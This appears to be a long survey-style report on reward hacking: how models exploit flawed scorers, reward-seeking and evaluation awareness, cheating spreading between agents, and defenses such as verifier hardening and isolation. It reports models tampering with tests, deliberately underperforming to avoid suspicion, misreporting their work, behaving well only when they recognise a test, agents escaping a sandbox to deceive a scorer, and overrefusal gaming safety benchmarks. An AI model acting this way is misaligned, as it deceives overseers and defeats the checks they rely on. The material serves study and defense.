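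Their remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), uses the model from before training as a reference. It computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives a reply when it sees only the request. Rewarding a higher ℓ directly fails, because repetitive text is easy to predict. CALIF therefore rewards a range of values instead. Before training, the reference model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The ℓ of the constrained reply sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the ℓ of the unconstrained reply sets the upper bound, ℓ₁. With v as the share of constraints that a reply satisfies, its reward is:

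| Likelihood of the reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | v |
| ℓ between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | v + 0.1 if v is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

GRPO can magnify this small bonus. If all eight replies in a group satisfy their constraint and four earn the bonus, dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The effect is weaker while the model still fails often. If four replies fail, two pass with a bare "config" and two pass with a proper answer, their advantages are −1.00, +0.90 and +1.09 respectively, so training still strongly reinforces the bare "config" answer.

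Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. This is less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction, but without the loss of quality. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show why the reward needs both bounds:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
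|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| Checks plus a direct reward for likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute because, when it was large enough to keep this model's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.0.

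CALIF assumes the reference model already answers requests well. If the model handles a request badly, the range describes bad answers, and a better answer could fall outside it. The method is therefore better suited to preserving quality than to improving it.

### Who checks the quality score?

The response quality scores also come from a language-model judge, which is GPT-5.6 Sol in most of these experiments. Its instructions mention depth and creativity, so it may prefer longer replies even when they aren't better. That could exaggerate the harm from IF-RLVR, which made replies shorter. But CALIF doesn't use a judge in training, so its models couldn't learn this judge's preferences.

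Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that score replies against lists of criteria. CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in 14. The results for Tülu on ComplexBench, one of the three, show where the gains and losses occurred:

| What the criteria cover | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 51.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Choice of words | 58.5 | 54.2 | 63.8 |
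| Meaning | 60.8 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| Usefulness and accuracy | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

IF-RLVR helped only with format and length, the criteria closest to its training constraints. On those criteria alone, both methods would appear to work equally well.

In another comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu with a reward that included a quality bonus from a Qwen judge, which used the same rating instructions as their evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the model's quality at 5.43, compared with 5.23 for CALIF. CALIF did better on all ten other measures, including constraint satisfaction. The judges were different models, but their shared instructions probably gave the judge-trained model an advantage on the quality rating.

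### Translation systems tuned to the metrics that rank them

Machine translation allows a larger-scale comparison with human judgment. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition, and its organizers publish an automatic ranking before people assess the translations. In 2025, this ranking combined five scores for most languages, three from metrics trained to predict human ratings (CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX) and two from language-model judges.

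Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that some systems had been optimized for these metrics, in training or when choosing among candidate translations. The organizers had included the judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had used the judges' scoring method as a reward model. Averaging several metrics helps only partly, because the trained metrics tend to agree and so can be wrong together.

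The human results supported the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human evaluators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation.

The automatic scores already contained a hint of this. For translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, the trained metrics and the judges disagreed about the two systems:

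| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

The exception was English to Bhojpuri, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35. The organizers had ranked that pair only by overlap with human translations, because they didn't trust the other metrics for a language with so little data. The system may just be weak in Bhojpuri. Rankings alone can't show how much of its lead elsewhere came from tuning to the metrics, but such tuning would produce this pattern.

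Switching to one other metric may not solve the problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) examined translation systems built by using a metric to filter training data or choose among candidate translations. In both cases, large gains on that metric became more likely to come with losses on other metrics and in human ratings. The distortion also affected metrics that correlate with the one in use. A held-out metric needs to make different errors from the metric used to build the system.

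### Alignment evaluations as targets

Researchers now optimize against safety benchmarks as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents used the benchmarks to guide their search but could not train on benchmark data.

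The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

closed share = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which discourages methods that exploit a single benchmark. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%.

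Chen and colleagues then tested the results in three ways:

- For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method with the highest target score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.
- They applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted.
- They ran Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behavior. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

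Some hidden benchmarks were more independent of the optimized tests than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in a document or tool result, the agents optimized single-reply tests, while the hidden benchmark tested an agent using tools. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing. Using new games rules out memorized games, but it is weaker evidence against learning the benchmark's quirks.

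Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the other two tests. Petri is the cleaner check because they selected nothing with it. Selection matters because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value.

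### One benchmark is a poor target

When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimize, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one of two related benchmarks and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

In a repeat of the test, three teams of agents each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method produced almost no average change on the others. Many of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse more often in general. This raises scores because a jailbreak benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

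For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the agents' leaderboard. Petri's ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. Even with several benchmarks, progress on the target eventually stopped predicting progress in the audit.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
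| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle. The benchmarks may provide no useful guidance beyond that point, or the small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations or to rule out slow improvement near the top. The method in the bottom row for deception improved every target benchmark but made the model more deceptive in the audit.

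### Costs outside the target

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced scores on IFEval, GSM8K or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. IFEval is useful here because the training targeted other behavior. The winning methods lowered IFEval scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check because each benchmark used only 200 or 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Passing therefore means that the model's abilities did not collapse, but they may still have declined substantially.

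In another experiment, the agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with Petri as the target. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6, so more than half of the apparent safety gain came only with excessive refusals.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, again using Petri as the target. In about 60 hours, the score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri generates new scenarios, so the early model couldn't have memorized them. But Petri both guided the training and measured its success, so this is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models. A model could also behave better only when it recognizes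 a test, so the researchers rejected versions that showed more signs of doing so.

These experiments all concern failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, where people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors. For such tasks, developers may lack both a reliable scorer to optimize and an independent one to hold out for evaluation.

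## Do models learn to cheat the scorer, and does the habit spread?

When Zhang rewarded small models for passing weak unit tests, the wrong programs that passed showed no sign of deliberate cheating. Larger models sometimes try to cheat the scorer instead of doing the task.

### Accident or design

Suppose a model has to write a function that shares cookies equally among people, and the only test uses Beth's 96 cookies and 16 people. A function that drops the remainder passes, though it would be wrong for 15 people. A function that returns 6 whenever it sees those two numbers also passes. If the model can edit the test file, it can make any function pass. The scorer gives a 1 in all three cases, although only the dropped remainder is an accidental error.

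Extra tests with other numbers would reject all of these functions without showing which ones the model had written specifically to pass the test. Finding that out requires reading the code and checking the files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to automate this. It gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where they could easily special-case the tests or edit the test files, then looked for cheating with held-out tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little.

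Agents with tools have more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* consists of tasks that an agent can cut short by skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information left near the task, or tampering with the evaluation code. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that such loopholes now concern evaluators as well as developers, because models may have learned to exploit them during training.

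The models that wrote "python" in the arithmetic experiments may only have repeated what had earned a reward. But a more capable model can form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may do excellent work as long as it believes that the grader rewards excellent work, but its behavior changes when that belief changes.

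### Signs of reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's o3 series. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action directed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning openly about the grader.

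Reading a model's reasoning therefore misses some cases, and Anthropic has also looked at its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe two of its results. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's, because it suggests that the model was using that representation to earn the reward.

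Some of the open reasoning is elaborate. One of Anthropic's system cards describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct labels and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 facing a wrong answer key during training. The model knew that the published answer was incorrect, but suspected that the key would reward it and reasoned that training would penalize the honest answer. It sometimes chose the answer it expected to score. This differs from Zhu and Kang's experiment, in which a wrong key rewarded a model for repeating its own mistakes, because here the model knew the right answer.

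### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to satisfy its users behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader when the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs that users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. Most of these conflicts were over harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or a one-line list comprehension.

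For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used comprehensions much more often than the second, the model was following the grader.

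Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognize that as a test. In one example, gpt-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred. An earlier design failed because it used documents about only one party's preference, and the models assumed the other parties shared it.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(r₁) − logit(r₂), where logit(r) = log(r / (1 − r))

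Here r₁ is how often the model uses the feature when it believes the grader favors it, and r₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader favors the opposite. A positive gap means the model uses the feature more often when it believes the grader favors it. In log-odds, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 59%, since there is little room above 90%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gap nearly always matched the party the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was less effective, which is plausible but also lets them avoid faulting the method.

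They then tested four checkpoints from the o3-series run, making 36 retrained copies of each. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose as training went on. Gaps between the other parties (users, leadership and a fictional EU law) changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python problems and smaller or uncertain on some other tasks.

The method can also test honesty. In one task, a supervisor has the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model can complete the task by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

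| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behavior changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. If a model like this behaves honestly in a test, it may be doing so only because it expects the test to reward honesty.

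The trend comes from one training run of one model family. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The method took a lot of tuning, and a gap near zero in a new model could mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. Some documents may have been more persuasive than others, but that can't easily explain the change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint got the same ones.

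The main experiments measure what the models did, not how much they reasoned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same run, which found that explicit reasoning about graders also increased.

### From one kind of task to another

The same method can show whether a model that has learned one way of cheating also pays more attention to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to change the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on the choice between comprehensions and loops. On short Python problems, the average difference in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned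 more than how to change them.

Writing Python to suit a grader's taste is harmless in itself. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites that research as a sign that the habit could extend to autonomous cyberattacks.

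Some models pick up the habit less easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less cheating than expected. EleutherAI suspects that models in the Qwen 3 family tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another. In its supervised fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS family carried cheating over much more readily. That fits the large effect on gpt-oss-120b, but experiments on this family may therefore overstate how far cheating spreads in other models.

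### From one agent to another

Cheating can also spread between agents that share messages. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym escaped an offline sandbox in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

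Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments used 20,111 agents, running on six frontier models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including those running on models that rarely cheated alone.

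Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labeled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later behavior. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen one earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

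Cheating can spread this way without training, because the agents respond to what they read. This matters for answer selection when several agents work on a problem and see each other's attempts. A scorer may correctly reject one agent's cheat, but if the attempt stays in the shared record, other agents can try variations until the scorer accepts one.

### Keeping a model from learning the habit

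Developers can respond to cheating in training by having a monitor flag it and subtracting a penalty from the reward. The monitor then becomes part of the scorer, and training favors cheating that the monitor misses.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a method called GRAFT on Anthropic's alignment blog. It adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags a rollout, the update from that rollout can change only these parameters, which the developer removes after training. In the experiments, removing them could prevent cheating while keeping what the model had learned about the task. It could even prevent cheating the monitor could not detect, presumably because the extra parameters had learned something that different ways of cheating have in common. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether the method would work on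 a frontier model with many unrelated ways to cheat.

Another approach changes the prompt and leaves the scorer alone. Anthropic studied inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to every training prompt and leaves it out when testing the model. In one of four settings, the training examples were programs that special-cased their tests. A model trained on them without the request learned to special-case tests, but a model trained with the request wrote correct solutions once it was removed. A likely reason is that the request already accounts for the cheating, so training does less to teach the model to cheat unasked.

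All four settings used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, so they don't show how the method works when a model discovers cheats through reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can reduce the wider effects of cheating but may still lead to unwanted behavior in other situations.

### How often do current models cheat?

Cheating was common even in the best models for much of 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five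 frontier models UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Frequent cheating inflates benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the security company Dreadnode audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions against cheating sometimes increased it in four models.

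The newest models cheat much less often on a reward-hacking benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. The benchmark covers 20 models and is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on December 1, 2026. According to Faisal, it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

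| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The order among those seven is less reliable, because there were only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

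Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion was bad work, but it wasn't necessarily aimed at a scorer. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

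### Better behavior, or better recognition of tests?

Two models could both cheat in 4% of test runs. One might cheat in 4% of its real work too. The other might recognize 90% of tests and never cheat on those, but cheat 40% of the time otherwise. Their test results wouldn't distinguish them, although the second model would be ten times as likely to cheat on a real task that it didn't mistake for a test.

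A November 2026 experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 shows why this is a concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model with a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into taking a shortcut, and compared the usual prompt with one that began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut, usual prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
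|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The drop from 57% to 34% under the usual prompt is some evidence of better behavior, though Fable 5.2 may have recognized the honeypot in some of those runs without being told. The drop from 34% to 7% shows that the model's beliefs about being tested can greatly affect its behavior. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used the wording change that had looked most revealing in earlier work, so a typical hint probably has a smaller effect.

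The added line may also work partly as an instruction, because telling a model that someone is measuring its behavior suggests that shortcuts are unwelcome. Dreadnode's explicit warnings had an effect of about the same size, though on different tasks and models. If so, Fable 5.2 is following a hint that Fable 5.1 ignored, not hiding anything. The result is still unwelcome for developers, since most real tasks come without the hint.

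Other observations in the same post make better behavior alone a less plausible explanation. On a benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Some of the cheating that graders flagged in Fable 5.2 looked at first like grader error, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code in ways that mattered. It also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose scorer had real flaws that nobody had planted as a trap. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The two models also had the same rate in Gray Swan's test.

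Anthropic's measurements show that models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model of the same generation as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge with access to readouts of the model's internal state concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed behavior. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

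In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It thinks updated training environments are the likely reason. OpenAI's low rates are harder to judge from the Fable experiment, which took place before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Both readings are probably partly right. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models take obvious shortcuts less often than models from earlier in 2026, and the differences in Gray Swan's table are too large to be noise. But a test rate of 1% or 4% is not a good estimate of how often a model would exploit a flawed scorer in a long training run or in real work. Tasks with accidental flaws, like the one in Terminal-Bench, are more informative than honeypots because they look like ordinary work.

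Anthropic has its own reason for caution, because its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as in those incidents. It has since added tests for the problem, including a misconfigured security exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

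## How can a scorer be made safer to optimise against?

Tests for cheating can miss what a model would do in training, so developers also try to reduce the scorer errors it could exploit. No single remedy deals with every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error, and that only seven studies had tried a defense against exploitable false positives in actual reinforcement learning.

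### Measuring the errors before training

A developer first needs to know the scorer's false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own replies, since these rates differ from one model to another. They can't be calculated from the scores alone, because a correct program and a wrong one that passes both get a 1. Someone has to check which replies are correct by reading them or using a slower, more thorough scorer.

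The main drawback is the labor of labeling replies. If a scorer accepts 10 of 100 wrong replies, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 4% to 16%. Labeling 400 wrong replies would narrow it to between 7% and 13%, if the scorer accepted the same proportion. Even a sample of that size can miss rare errors. A trick that appears in one reply in a thousand has only a 33% chance of appearing in a random sample of 400, but a long training run would produce it many times.

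### Searching for wrong answers that pass

Fuzzing means feeding a scorer large numbers of generated replies to find wrong ones that it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends doing this before training and comparing a permissive version of the scorer with a stricter one. For Beth's problem, the permissive version could accept any reply that contains the reference number, and the stricter one only replies that end with it. A person then reads only the replies that one version accepts and the other rejects, which would include the list of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

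Language models can search more inventively. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), often in several ways. Blocking one exploit therefore leaves others open, so the researchers built a loop of three steps:

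1. A hacker model, which can read the scorer's code, tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A fixer model changes the scorer to reject that exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

This loop used Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the repaired scorers. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast code for graphics chips.

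| Share that passes | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The loop worked better on KernelBench, where all the tasks share one scorer and a repair made for one task protects the rest. On Terminal Bench, the repaired scorers also rejected honest work more often. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test stopped models from faking a result, but it also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the objective.

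The 98% for honest attempts on KernelBench came only after the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defenses. Before that change, the scorer rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The solver was a single stored solution that never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, and the fixer had blocked that function along with the exploits.

### Checking the repairs

Rajan measured how often repairs to a scorer reject correct work. A language model wrote tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified, and Rajan ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the patch, for reasons such as a wrong import path. Adding these tests to a training environment would replace false positives with false negatives.

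Repairs need to be checked by running the new tests, not only by asking a model whether they work. In a run without this check, a model judge concluded that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests showed that they had repaired only one. Gupta and Joshi's survey still quotes 9 of 11 repaired tasks, from an earlier version of the audit that relied on the judge. Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test, when run, accepts the reference and rejects the wrong patch. By this standard, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B.

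The checks are cheap to run. Checking 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost about $14 in API fees, while the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. But a test that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct ones, so a developer should also run it on correct programs written by several models.

Developers can also repair a judge by fine-tuning it on phrases that have fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

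### Which errors to repair first

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared two repairs to a scorer that removed the same number of errors. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using a scorer that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems. One was the same on every problem, and the other was different on each.

Training brought true accuracy to 98.7% after the researchers removed the shared error, but to 90.9% when they removed the separate errors instead. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 points. The training score was at least 97.3% in every case, so it did not reveal the lower true accuracy.

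This happens because all the problems share the model's weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. An error therefore tends to spread if it is rewarded on most problems. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But its direction fits earlier results, in which the trigger "python" worked on every sum and ruined the model, while scattered errors in MBPP's tests did little harm.

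### Renaming the objects

Some false positives come from answers that fit only the cases the scorer checks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual scorer only checks whether the rule labels the listed trains correctly, so it also accepts "train0 is eastbound, train1 is not".

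One remedy is an isomorphic test, which runs the same rule on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works, but a rule that names `train0` fails. The test needs no new labels and little computation. In this test, GPT-5 Nano was found to have relied on names in 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 in only one.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with each scorer. With the usual scorer, the training reward and the isomorphic score began to diverge at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10, by step 500. With the isomorphic scorer, the gap stayed near zero.

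This is good evidence for one type of puzzle and one model. The test catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that fits the listed trains only because of a coincidence in their colors passes both versions, so catching it would require testing the rule on new trains.

### Keeping the scorer out of the model's reach

Adding tests doesn't help if the model can edit the test file. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym can therefore run a task's tests in a fresh sandbox after the agent has finished. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much such isolation helps on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They ran each task's reference solution, recorded which files it changed, and copied only files from those locations to a separate sandbox for scoring. They then applied a hacker-fixer loop that also replayed known correct solutions after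 each repair. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | Isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks by a model that can read the scorer | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone blocked more than half of the attacks made without hints, without harming honest solutions. It did little against a model that could read the scorer's code, because that model could still write outputs to suit the checks. Repeated repairs helped more than a single repair. When the fixer made one repair after seeing up to 15 attacks, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, 83.3% of the attacks by a model that could read the scorer still worked.

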